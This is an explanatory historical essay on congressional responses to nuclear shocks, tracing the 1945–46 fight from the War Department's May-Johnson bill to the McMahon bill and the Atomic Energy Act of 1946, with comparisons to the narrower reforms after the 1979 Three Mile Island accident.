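# Congressional responses to the atomic bomb and the Three Mile Island accident

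## Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and how Congress acts after a shock

The United States Congress has twice made important decisions about nuclear energy after a sudden event. In August 1945 American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with a weapon that almost nobody in Congress had known about. Within a year Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the 1946 Act), which put the whole technology under a government monopoly run by a civilian commission. In March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted. This time Congress amended the existing system rather than writing a new founding statute, and left most of the reform to the regulator and the companies that ran the reactors. Writers on artificial intelligence often cite nuclear precedents when they ask how a legislature might respond to a shock from AI, and they can draw very different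 lessons depending on which episode they have in mind.

### Fission, bombs and reactors

The nucleus of an atom consists of protons and neutrons. When a uranium nucleus absorbs a neutron, it can split into two lighter nuclei, a process called fission. These together weigh slightly less than the original, and the missing mass becomes energy. Fission also releases two or three neutrons. If on average at least one of them splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. If each fission causes two more, about eighty generations are enough to split a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, this takes roughly a millionth of a second.

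Very few materials can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. More than 99 per cent of it is uranium-238, which cannot do so. Only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, which can. The two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate them by mass, which differs by only about one per cent. This process is called enrichment. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, notes that a single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram.

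Another route to a bomb starts with uranium-238. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, in steps, into plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Plutonium fissions even more readily than uranium-235, and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used fuel. But the builder first needs a working reactor, and then a chemical plant where people handle intensely radioactive material from behind thick shielding.

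The 1946 Act covered enriched uranium and plutonium with one term, "fissionable material", which is usually called "fissile material" today. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes obtaining this material as a necessary but technically challenging step for any state or terrorist group that wants a bomb. Designing the weapon was also hard, but the material was the bottleneck. In the 1940s it came only from a few enormous plants, which gave legislators something physical to control.

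A bomb's designers want the chain reaction to grow as far as possible before the device blows itself apart. They use nearly pure fissionable material and almost instantly bring together more than a critical mass, the smallest quantity that can sustain the reaction. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT. The operators of a power reactor want a steady reaction, in which each fission causes exactly one more. They slow the neutrons with a moderator (water in most power reactors, graphite in the earliest ones), because slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more easily, and they absorb surplus neutrons with control rods. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is nuclear energy?* explains that the heat boils water and the steam turns a turbine and a generator.

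The fuel also differs. Most power reactors need uranium with only 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, whereas weapon-grade uranium usually contains more than 90 per cent. At low enrichment, a chain reaction needs too much uranium for any practical weapon, so a power reactor cannot explode as an atomic bomb does.

The fragments of split atoms in a reactor's fuel keep producing heat after the operators stop the chain reaction, at first about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power. If the cooling fails, the fuel can overheat, melt and release radioactive material. That was the hazard at Three Mile Island, and it is why people who live near a reactor may need an evacuation plan.

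Nuclear weapons and nuclear power share equipment. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can, with changes, enrich it for bombs, and every reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes some plutonium. Congress in 1946 could not simply leave bombs to the government and power stations to private firms, because anyone who owned a reactor would also own a source of bomb material.

### The Manhattan Project

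In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to warn President Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany seemed to be interested. The government's first outlay on the bomb, in February 1940, was $6,000. In June 1942 Roosevelt gave the construction work to the Army, whose Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command in September. That December a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago, at a power of half a watt. Groves's organisation then built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State and a bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Nobody knew which way of making fissionable material would work, so the Army pursued several at once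 and in most cases went from research to full-scale plants without a pilot stage. At its peak the project employed 130,000 people, a workforce that the Department of Energy compares to that of the car industry. The project cost about $2.2 billion, against an original estimate of $148 million. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, puts the cost at $22 billion in 2008 dollars and spending in the peak year at 0.4 per cent of the economy.

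The bomb project was so secret that many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Gosling judges that the secrecy irritated the scientists but freed Groves from ordinary peacetime politics, since he could count on money as long as the White House supported him. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who asked about the project. In February 1944, as Stine recounts, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing of its purpose. So in the autumn of 1945, legislators had to write a law for a technology they had funded but never examined.

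### How Congress writes nuclear law

The rules of the House and Senate divide subjects among standing committees. A bill goes first to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. The committee decides which bills deserve hearings, rewrites some and lets most of them die. A new technology does not clearly belong to any one committee. In 1945 senators argued over who should handle atomic energy before they created a special committee for it. From 1946 to 1977 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both chambers, had exclusive jurisdiction. Several committees then divided the subject, so by 1979 no single group of legislators controlled what Congress did about reactors.

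The 1946 Act was a stand-alone law, but Congress makes many other laws by adding provisions to routine bills. It generally funds an agency in two steps. An authorization act permits the spending and sets its terms, and a separate appropriations act supplies the money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has licensed and inspected civilian reactors since 1975, needed a new authorization every year or two, and members could use each one to change the agency's powers and duties as well as its budget. Congress made much of its reactor law after Three Mile Island this way. Adding reforms to an authorization bill is quicker than passing a new statute, but it limits them to what fits in a bill meant mainly to keep the agency running.

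The House and Senate must pass identical text before a bill can go to the president. When their versions differ, each chamber can appoint members to a conference committee, which negotiates a single version that both chambers then vote on without amending. A few legislators can therefore undo changes that a whole chamber approved. In July 1946, according to Gosling, a conference committee removed most of the substantive amendments the House had made to the atomic energy bill.

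This history involves two kinds of commission. An independent commission is a permanent agency that can issue rules with the force of law. Its members serve fixed, staggered terms after the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, had five members, as does the NRC. Congress allowed the president to dismiss members of either commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, so that decisions would not change with every shift at the White House. A presidential commission of inquiry, such as the Kemeny Commission that President Jimmy Carter appointed after the 1979 accident, investigates, reports and disbands. It cannot issue such rules, and it depends on Congress for authority to compel witnesses and on Congress, the president or the regulator to act on its recommendations.

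### Focusing events

Political scientists call this kind of shock a focusing event, meaning a sudden, unpredictable event that pushes a subject to the top of the political agenda. In the usual definition, it also does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, and officials learn of it at about the same time as everyone else. Officials and industries therefore lose their usual chance to manage the news before the public hears it.

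In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland compared what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that the politics differed by type of disaster. The damage from the 1989 wreck of the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska was visible on television, and public outrage broke a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over an oil spill cleanup law. The results of Three Mile Island were less concrete. The accident's effects were intangible, and supporters and opponents of nuclear power had already taken firm positions.

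In a later workshop paper, Birkland (2018) describes a modest effect: an event gives people who already want a particular policy better arguments for it. Birkland is cautious about the stronger idea that a shock makes plain what is wrong and so hastens the right remedy. On this view, the proposals that advocates have ready beforehand matter a great deal, and so does the strength of their opponents.

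Hiroshima is an odd fit for the definition. The bomb had been kept so secret that most members of Congress learned of it when the public did, from President Harry Truman's announcement. But it harmed an enemy city, and Americans saw a demonstration of their own government's power, whereas the victims of a hurricane or an oil spill see a failure. None of Birkland's four types of disaster resembles it, so his findings apply much more directly to Three Mile Island than to Hiroshima.

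### What Congress found in 1945 and in 1979

In August 1945 the United States had no atomic energy law and no atomic industry. The government owned the plants and the fissionable material, and private firms took part only as its contractors. There were no commercial reactors or licensing system for companies or agencies to defend. Without a new law, the Army would have stayed in charge under wartime powers that could not last. Almost everyone involved therefore wanted a law, but they fought over its contents, beginning with the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted.

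By March 1979, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 had opened nuclear power to private companies, and the NRC could already write rules, order repairs and suspend licences. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011* counts 70 operable power reactors at the end of 1978 and 69 at the end of 1979. The agency treats Three Mile Island 2, the damaged unit, as permanently shut from the year of the accident, although it kept its licence for several more years.

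By the end of 1978 federal regulators had issued 175 construction permits but only 81 full-power operating licences. Utilities later abandoned many of the unfinished plants, but they had already spent billions of dollars on others. A company then needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, usually at low power for tests before full power. A nearly finished plant could therefore still be waiting for its operating licence when an accident happened elsewhere, as the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, was. Enough other plants received licences for the number of operable units to reach 111 in 1989, even though regulators issued only two construction permits in 1979 and none from 1980 to 2011. The accident was not the only reason permits stopped, because utilities had been cancelling orders since the mid-1970s, when growth in electricity demand slowed and building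 costs rose.

In 1979, the NRC could also have changed the rules for every reactor in the country without a new law, so legislators who disliked all the available bills had much less reason to compromise than after the atomic bomb. This probably helps to explain why the later response was so much narrower, though the two shocks also differed in scale. The atomic bombs killed well over a hundred thousand people, while the reactor accident killed nobody at the time. With only two cases, it is hard to say how much of the difference in response came from the existing regulator and how much from the size of the shock.

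The table lists the main events. The dates up to 1947 come from Gosling's chronology, and those for the break-up of the AEC come from the Department of Energy.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1944 | Leaders of the Manhattan Project appoint a committee to plan the government's postwar role in atomic energy |
| 16 July 1945 | The Army tests the first atomic bomb, in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
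| 3 October 1945 | Truman urges Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill |
| 20 December 1945 | Senator Brien McMahon introduces a substitute |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the 1946 Act |
| 1 January 1947 | The AEC takes over from the Army |
| 30 August 1954 | President Dwight Eisenhower signs the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
| 1957 | The first US nuclear power station starts up |
| 11 October 1974 | President Gerald Ford signs the Energy Reorganization Act, which splits up the AEC |
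| 19 January 1975 | The NRC begins work |
| 1977 | Congress abolishes the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy |
| 28 March 1979 | Accident at Three Mile Island 2 |
| October 1979 | The Kemeny Commission reports |
| December 1979 | Utilities found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants |
| 30 June 1980 | Carter signs an NRC authorization act with new safety requirements |
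| 1989 | The NRC grants Shoreham a full-power licence; its owner agrees with New York State to close it |

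## The Army's bill for controlling atomic energy, 1944 to December 1945

Work on an atomic energy law began about a year before Hiroshima, among the few people who knew that a bomb was coming. In July 1944 Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, wrote a proposal for domestic legislation with James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the same effort, and their colleague Irvin Stewart. Conant gave it to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, in September. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, was reluctant to spend project money on anything beyond winning the war. But the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, commissioned a study of the postwar years, and the project's governing committee ordered another. Both studies recommended a large government-supported programme with military, scientific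 and industrial parts.

In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up a secret group of senior officials and scientific administrators, including Bush and Conant. It was called the Interim Committee because its members expected a permanent body to replace it. The committee is best known for recommending, on 1 June, that the United States use the bomb against Japan without warning, but Stimson had also asked it to consider postwar law. That month it gave the job of preparing a bill to one of its members, George Harrison, an insurance company president working as Stimson's assistant. Harrison brought in two War Department lawyers, Brigadier General Kenneth Royall and William Marbury. They started from the Bush-Conant proposal and modelled the organisation the bill would create on the Manhattan Project.

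### The Royall-Marbury draft

The lawyers proposed a part-time commission of nine members, with five civilians, two Army officers and two Navy officers. The commission could acquire property, run plants, conduct research and regulate every form of nuclear energy, and it would set its own rules for security, administration and audit. Its members would have no fixed terms, and the president would have only limited power to dismiss them. Four advisory boards of technically qualified people would cover military applications, industrial uses, research and medicine. A full-time administrator and a deputy would do the daily work. Royall and Marbury wanted experts to control nuclear energy with as little political interference as possible.

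The committee went through the draft on 19 July 1945, three days after the test in New Mexico. The notes of the Interim Committee (1945) show that its scientific members disliked several features that other scientists would attack in public that autumn. Bush and Conant wanted an all-civilian commission. Royall defended the military seats, arguing that most of the field was military and that Congress would probably act faster if the membership reflected this. Harrison thought that a military advisory board would protect the services well enough if the president could also hand the whole field to the military in a war or an emergency. Groves suggested requiring that some members have military experience, without making them representatives of the Army or Navy. The notes record no agreement on the point.

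Conant also worried about the commission's sweeping powers over university research. Karl Compton, Arthur's brother and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested letting laboratories work freely on experiments that released less than a set amount of energy. The committee agreed that the bill should require the commission to define a limit of this kind. Bush considered the censorship provisions too broad and wanted the law to permit any publication that did not endanger national security. The others generally agreed that too much secrecy could cause the United States to lose its lead.

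The committee decided to pay commissioners by the day because it thought salaried posts would attract political pressure. The administrator would earn about $15,000 a year and the deputy about $12,000. Groves asked that the administrator work under general rules and not need the commission's approval for individual decisions. Together, these choices would have left most of the practical power with two full-time officials, overseen by nine part-time commissioners.

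Everyone at the meeting worked for the War Department or the wartime research effort, and nobody came from Congress or the project's own laboratories. Two lieutenants from the Manhattan District, who had been collecting material for a law to control atomic energy, then revised the draft. Royall and Marbury could not consult the Attorney General and other government lawyers until Hiroshima ended the secrecy.

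The draft reached Truman in August. Gosling writes that the affected agencies approved it, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes surprise in Washington that no agency had cleared it, not even the Bureau of the Budget, which normally reviewed the administration's bills. Departments did receive copies for comment, and the State Department objected because it was still trying to work out an international agreement. But the review lasted only a few weeks and did not change the bill's basic design.

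### The bill in Congress

The War Department's bill was not the first to reach Congress. *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a short item in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported in early September that McMahon had introduced a bill to put atomic energy under federal control and ban its private exploitation. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, had meanwhile moved to create a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to study the subject. The Interim Committee met on 28 September to discuss its strategy.

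Truman sent Congress a message on 3 October (Truman Library, 1945). He urged quick action because the people who ran the plants were preparing to leave, largely since nobody could tell them what national policy would be. He asked for a commission, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, to take over the government's plants and stockpiles. It would buy or seize minerals, license the use of its property, and make security rules backed by penalties. Truman conceded that these measures might seem drastic, but considered the forces involved "too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts". He also recommended that the commission interfere as little as possible with private research. The message named no bill and did not mention military seats, the administrator or the limits on the president's power to dismiss commissioners.

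Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, introduced the War Department's bill that day. Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced it in the Senate, where the chairman of the corresponding committee was away at a labour conference in Paris. The bill became known as the May-Johnson bill. May sent it to his committee and held a hearing on 9 October. Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse. In July Conant had worried about applying those powers to universities. Members of the Interim Committee had evidently settled their differences in private and then defended the result as a group.

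The *Chicago Sun* ran a headline accusing the War Department of trying to railroad the bill through Congress. May's committee held a second day of hearings on 18 October. The catalogue entry for the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945) lists 141 printed pages for both days, very little for a law that would have governed a $2 billion industry.

The Senate was slower. According to the Congressional Record (1945), it sent every other bill introduced on 3 October to a committee but ordered Johnson's to "lie on the table", where no committee could begin work on it. Vandenberg then delayed it with what Gosling calls a parliamentary manoeuvre. He had already asked for a joint committee, and sending the bill to the Military Affairs Committee would have decided in advance that atomic energy was a military subject. The dispute over jurisdiction gave opponents time to organise before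 the Senate had considered the bill's contents.

### The scientists' objections

Many scientists at the Chicago laboratory and Oak Ridge had accepted military control of their work as a wartime necessity and expected it to end with the war. They saw the May-Johnson bill as an attempt to prolong that control. Two of the bill's best-known critics were Leo Szilard, the physicist who had drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, and Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered heavy hydrogen.

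Scientists objected most strongly to the secrecy provisions. Anyone who broke the commission's security rules could face up to ten years in prison and a fine, which was $10,000 according to some histories and $100,000 according to Gosling. Physicists normally publish their results so that others can check them. Under the bill, a researcher who misjudged what the commission considered secret would risk a long prison sentence. Time reported that scientists thought the bill reflected the Army's belief that the atom was mainly a weapon, while they saw it as a subject for open research.

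Critics' other main worry was the administrator. The bill expressly allowed military officers to serve as administrator and deputy, the two full-time posts, and critics expected whoever held them to dominate the part-time commissioners. The bill also emphasised that the administrator must keep the deputy fully informed. Suspicious readers inferred that one post was meant for the Army and the other for the Navy, and that each service wanted to be sure of learning what the other was doing.

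Atomic scientists had almost no experience of politics but learned quickly. Those at Chicago formed the Atomic Scientists of Chicago. According to the Nuclear Museum, the group enlisted Edward Levi, a law professor at the university, who argued that the government could not support a bill that passed judgement on how best to carry out research. In November groups from several sites joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. Members testified before congressional committees, talked to reporters and won the support of other public organisations. Gosling credits this organised opposition in Washington with slowing the bill.

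The project's most eminent physicists did not join the campaign. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, Enrico Fermi, and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, all found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. They had sat on the panel that advised the Interim Committee, so they had worked with the bill's sponsors for months. Oppenheimer told Congress in October that the support of Bush and Conant was itself a strong argument for the bill. The three physicists may also have shared Truman's fear that scientists would leave the laboratories while Congress argued. Younger scientists had no such connection with the drafters and could judge the bill only by its text.

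### Whether it was a military bill

Opponents of the bill described the choice as one between civilian and military control, and their description has lasted. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* likewise says that Congress, and eventually Truman, rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power.

The drafting history supports this only in part. The Royall-Marbury draft gave civilians five of the nine seats, and two of the bill's main sponsors had wanted them to have all nine. There is also little sign that the Army meant to keep the project. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* states that policymakers expected to turn it over to a largely civilian commission, and that Groves at first thought this would happen soon after the war. Groves planned to "hold the line" until someone else took charge, which meant keeping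 the plants and their staff in working order.

But a civilian majority would have mattered less than it appeared to. The commissioners would have met occasionally, while the administrator, who could be a general, ran the plants every day. Four officers who agreed would have needed only one civilian vote to carry a decision. The critics could not know what Groves intended, and a law outlasts the people who first apply it. They were right that the text allowed military control, although they had little evidence that anyone planned it.

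The stronger complaint was that the commissioners would have answered to almost nobody, even if all nine had been civilians. They would have controlled a secret industry and served indefinite terms, and the president could hardly have removed them. The committee also wanted them to be able to certify some spending as necessary in the national interest, so that government auditors could not examine it in detail. The sponsors saw this independence as protection from politics. It resembled the freedom Groves had during the war, but it was much harder to defend in peacetime.

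### What the early start gained and lost

Because the lawyers had a working draft before Hiroshima, the administration could put a complete bill before Congress eight weeks after the bombing. The War Department had the kind of ready-made proposal that Birkland considers valuable after a shock. Legislators had no precedents to follow, and the parties had not taken sides.

Because of the secrecy that had allowed this head start, Royall and Marbury could not show the draft to members of Congress or most of the project's scientists without revealing the bomb. As a result, apart from several provisions that Bush and Conant had warned them about, they did not know which ones would cause trouble. Royall had expected the military seats to bring prompt action by Congress, but suspicion of the Army became the opponents' best argument. The sponsors could have spent September consulting the laboratories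 and the Senate, but they chose to move quickly. A single day of hearings with three friendly witnesses made it look as if the Army wanted to hide the bill.

It is unclear how much a slower approach would have helped. Vandenberg wanted a joint committee before anyone had seen the text, and some scientists would have fought any bill with strict secrecy rules. Still, the sponsors lost potential allies. Truman's message shows that he wanted a powerful commission, and most of the scientists agreed that the government should control fissionable material.

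The bill passed easily through May's committee, which reported a revised version, H.R. 4566, with a dissent from some members. The full House never voted on it, although the National WWII Museum writes that it "sailed through the House". As support fell away late in the year, Truman stopped backing the bill. Vandenberg's proposal for a joint committee also failed to win approval, but McMahon persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. The Interim Committee, which had formally disbanded in November, met once more in December to discuss amendments to its bill. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute, with five full-time commissioners and no special provision for serving officers.

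## The McMahon bill and the fight over civilian control, December 1945 to August 1946

When the Senate created McMahon's special committee, it took atomic energy away from its own Military Affairs Committee, which would normally have handled Johnson's copy of the War Department bill. According to the American Institute of Physics, the eleven members were to make a complete and continuing study of the development, use and control of atomic energy. Not all of them opposed the Army, since they included Johnson himself, Vandenberg and Thomas Hart, a retired admiral. The House made no such change, so any bill that passed the Senate would still go to May's Military Affairs Committee, which had already approved the War Department's version.

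### The bill and its supporters

McMahon's bill, S. 1717, met most of the complaints about the May-Johnson bill. Its five full-time commissioners could run the programme themselves. The bill made no exception for serving officers, which kept them off the commission because federal law had reserved civilian offices for civilians since 1870. The government would own all fissionable material. The section headed "Dissemination of Information" was meant to get scientific results into circulation. Alex Wellerstein (2013) writes in *Liminal 1946* that the bill looked like something the scientists would have written, and that at first it had no secrecy provisions.

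The special committee had held daily hearings on atomic energy before McMahon introduced the bill, and it began hearings on the bill itself on 22 January. Over five months it questioned 110 scientists, officers and industrialists and filled four printed volumes, whereas May's committee had spent two days on the War Department's bill.

On 1 February 1946 Truman replied to McMahon's request for his views on the bill (Truman Library, 1946). In October he had asked Congress for a commission without specifying who should sit on it. Now he wanted one made up "exclusively of civilians", though former officers could serve, and he preferred three members to five. He wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, with no private patents in that field. Firms could develop devices that used atomic energy, but patent holders would have to license their patents for a reasonable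 royalty. Truman also asked Congress to make sure that controls on information did not stifle science. He wanted the law passed quickly because the commission would have to carry out any international agreement on inspection and production.

Groves opposed the bill. According to Gosling, he objected to its weak security, too little military presence and full-time posts. Groves thought more eminent people would agree to serve part time, but critics of the May-Johnson bill had already made part-time posts look suspicious, and he was a poor person to defend them.

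The scientists took their case to the public. Their federation worked with an Emergency Conference for Civilian Control of Atomic Energy, and they drew in groups outside physics, including the Farm Bureau, veterans' organisations and women's clubs. The National WWII Museum suggests that they succeeded because Americans, who had rarely seen scientists in politics, thought them worth listening to, and because the public did not want another, deadlier world war. Civilian control was also easier to explain to these groups than the rules for publishing research, which had been the scientists' first grievance.

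### The spy case

On 16 February 1946 the press reported that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected, and that Canadian authorities had arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session with J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, and Groves. Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the Canadian side of the wartime project, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents.

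Wellerstein writes that Groves leaked the Gouzenko story to the press, though this account cites no document for the leak. Groves was not especially worried about the spy ring, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important, but the story badly damaged the campaign against secrecy. The motive is plausible, since the news broke two weeks after Truman endorsed the main features of a bill that Groves disliked.

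In April the committee rewrote the section on information and changed its heading from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The new text created Restricted Data, a category of atomic information that is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government declassifies it. According to Wellerstein, this was the last of several awkward attempts to let the commission enforce secrecy without letting it decide what was secret. The drafters defined the secret field in the statute and gave the commission only the power to release information from it. Limiting the commission's discretion in this way made the secrecy rule much wider.

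The May-Johnson bill would have let its commission write rules about what was secret, much as the Army and Navy did with their own documents. Wellerstein considers the replacement worse because it set up a separate system for one technology and covered everything in the field by default. The scientists hardly fought it because their movement had lost momentum by April and they wanted any law that did not put the military in charge.

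Meanwhile, the government's foreign policy was moving away from secrecy. In March the State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which Oppenheimer helped write. It proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and inspect the plants that used it, and it relied on these controls rather than on secrecy. Soviet spying was more serious than the Canadian case suggested. In December 1946, four months after the Act became law, an Army codebreaker deciphered a 1944 Soviet cable that listed scientists at Los Alamos, and the same codebreaking later exposed Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied there. Those losses happened while the Army was guarding the project. Had legislators known this in the spring, it would have been much harder to argue that officers would keep the secret better than civilians.

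### The Vandenberg amendment

Vandenberg first insisted that the armed forces have seats on the commission, but he dropped this demand in return for a formal channel between the services and the commissioners. In March the committee adopted his first version of this channel, a board of officers whom the commission would have to consult on any matter the board itself considered relevant to the common defence and security. In 1946 that could have covered almost all the commission's work, including research and power stations, and the scientists' allies protested that it indirectly restored military control.

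The April version limited the committee's role to military applications, such as the manufacture and storage of bombs and the secrecy of weapon designs. It also settled the name, the Military Liaison Committee, and let the Secretaries of War and the Navy choose its members. The commission had to consult the officers and keep them fully informed. The officers had no vote or veto, but they could take objections to the two secretaries, and either secretary could take them to the president, whose decision was final.

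The Vandenberg amendment changed the War Department's position. Robert Patterson, the Secretary of War, had presented the May-Johnson bill to Congress in October 1945. In June 1946 he and the Under Secretary of the Navy told May's committee that the amendment gave the services ample protection.

The special committee unanimously sent its bill to the Senate on 19 April. The Senate passed it by voice vote on 1 June, so there is no record of how each senator voted. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Power* described a bill with sponsors in both parties, designed to work smoothly with any system of international control.

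### The House

May's committee held hearings from 11 to 26 June and reported the bill on 10 July. Newspapers and radio commentators had accused May of obstruction, and the Congressional Record (1946) for 17 July shows that he spent much of his opening speech denying it. May said that he had called hearings on the War Department's bill quickly because Truman had asked for speed. He said that he had proposed three times that the committee send S. 1717 to the floor unchanged, but the members preferred to go through it line by line. Dewey Short of Missouri, who managed the Republicans' time, called the accusation "a dirty lie". The dates partly support the two men, since the committee finished in under six weeks and the Senate had taken five months.

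Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican, asked for two more hours of debate because even members who had studied the bill for six months were confused. She got one, for a total of five. Helen Gahagan Douglas of California, who sponsored the bill in the House, defended what remained of its provisions for sharing information. She argued that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that open research could keep the country ahead in science.

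Many House members wanted a stricter bill. The House voted 99 to 94 to strike the Senate's provision on sharing industrial information with other countries. *Industrial Uses* (1946), a short report in New Zealand's Evening Star, gives the argument of Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, that the clause amounted to a promise to give away industrial secrets. On 20 July the House passed its amended bill 265 to 79.

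A conference committee then met for most of three days to reconcile the House and Senate texts. It dealt with 71 House amendments, many of them clerical. The table shows how it settled the main ones, according to the conferees' statement in the Congressional Record (1946) for 26 July.

| Subject | House amendment | Conference decision |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | At least one serving officer, and at most two, among the five members | Dropped |
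| Director of Military Application (the official in charge of weapons work) | Must be a member of the armed forces | Kept |
| Patents | Replaced the Senate's strict controls with a power to buy or condemn patent rights | Dropped |
| Publishing data | Only by unanimous vote of the commission | Dropped |
| Industrial information for other countries | Removed the Senate's promise to share it once Congress found safeguards effective | Replaced by a ban on sharing it until Congress made that finding |
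| Penalties for the gravest offences | Death possible, and at least ten years in prison | Death or life imprisonment possible, but only for intent to injure the United States and on a jury's recommendation; no minimum |
| Security checks | FBI to investigate and certify contractors, licensees and staff | FBI to investigate and report; the commission to decide |
| Supplying the armed forces | President may order the commission to give them fissionable material and may let them make weapons | Kept |
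| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Eleven members from each chamber | Dropped; nine from each |

Gosling's judgement that the conference removed most of the House's substantive changes fits the commission and patents, the two subjects members argued about most, but not secrecy. The Senate accepted about two-thirds of the 71 amendments, some in altered form, and the death penalty and FBI investigations survived. The conference was stricter about sharing information with other countries than the House, which had only deleted a promise. R. Ewing Thomason, the Texas Democrat who presented the agreement to the House, told members that the agreed bill protected the secret of the bomb more strongly than the version they had passed.

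Thomason had also prepared for the argument over the military seat by sending the conference report early that morning to Dwight Eisenhower, then the Army's Chief of Staff. Eisenhower telephoned about two hours later to say that the Army did not want an officer on the commission and that the Vandenberg amendment satisfied the War Department. Carl Durham of North Carolina, who had voted for the House's version on the floor, said the conference discussion had persuaded him that the Senate's arrangement would work better.

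The conferees had more trouble with patents. They called in Fritz Lanham, the Texas Democrat behind the House's patent section, to explain it, and then split. Byron Miller, one of the people most responsible for writing the law, described the outcome in a law review article, *A Law Is Passed* (1948). Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a polemic by a supporter of nuclear power, quotes Miller's account of a 90-minute speech by Senator Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican. Millikin had concluded that only the Senate's section could both protect the secret and serve the public, since taxpayers had paid to develop the whole field. A majority of the conferees from each chamber agreed.

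J. Parnell Thomas, a New Jersey Republican, was the only conferee who refused to sign the conference agreement. He called it a "skim-milk version" of the House bill and said the House had won the skirmishes and the Senate the big battles. Both chambers approved the agreement on 26 July, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August.

### What civilian control meant

Time presented the dispute as a matter of principle, in which the senators held out for an all-civilian commission and the House backed down. Among the law's opponents, Thomas warned that the Army's engineers and intelligence officers would leave Oak Ridge "to a man", and that some of their replacements would owe their jobs to political patronage. Carl Curtis of Nebraska saw no more reason to take the Army out of the bomb business than out of aviation or artillery. The law did treat the bomb differently from other weapons.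 The services bought their other weapons and ran their own arsenals, but a civilian agency would now develop, make and at first store the most powerful weapon they had.

Other evidence suggests that the argument was mostly about who should be in charge, and that there was wide agreement on what those in charge should do. TIME's *The Congress* observed in 1946 that the senators all wanted to keep the atomic secret, though scientists insisted there was none, and disagreed mainly about who should guard it. Truman had asked for a government monopoly both in October and in his letter. By the time of the votes, Wellerstein points out, few legislators held the scientists' more liberal views, and the bill's main opponents in Congress thought it too lax on security. The April changes satisfied most of these opponents.

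Almost nobody in Congress wanted private firms to own plutonium, but many members opposed government control of inventions. Forest Harness, an Indiana Republican, said that the Senate's patent section did what socialists had sought for half a century. The House had voted for Lanham's alternative, but it lost in conference, largely because the conferees wanted to protect the secret of the bomb. When Hatton Sumners of Texas asked whether they had let patents suffer rather than risk revealing it, Thomason said that was exactly right, because anyone could read patent applications at the Patent Office. Members who disliked the government monopoly therefore accepted it as a security measure.

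The claim of a civilian victory is accurate, then, but it describes who would hold the power better than the power itself. The scientists defeated military control but ended up with a broader secrecy rule on publishing than the one they had fought, and with a possible death sentence for the worst offences. Wellerstein is unimpressed by McMahon's explanation that putting free exchange and strict control side by side in one law would lead to rational discussion of the space between them.

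Secrecy also kept the Senate from seeing Roosevelt's wartime agreements with Britain, beginning at Quebec in 1943, on sharing atomic information after the war. Senators therefore did not know that the bill's ban on exchanging information broke with those agreements. McMahon told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen the Quebec Agreement.

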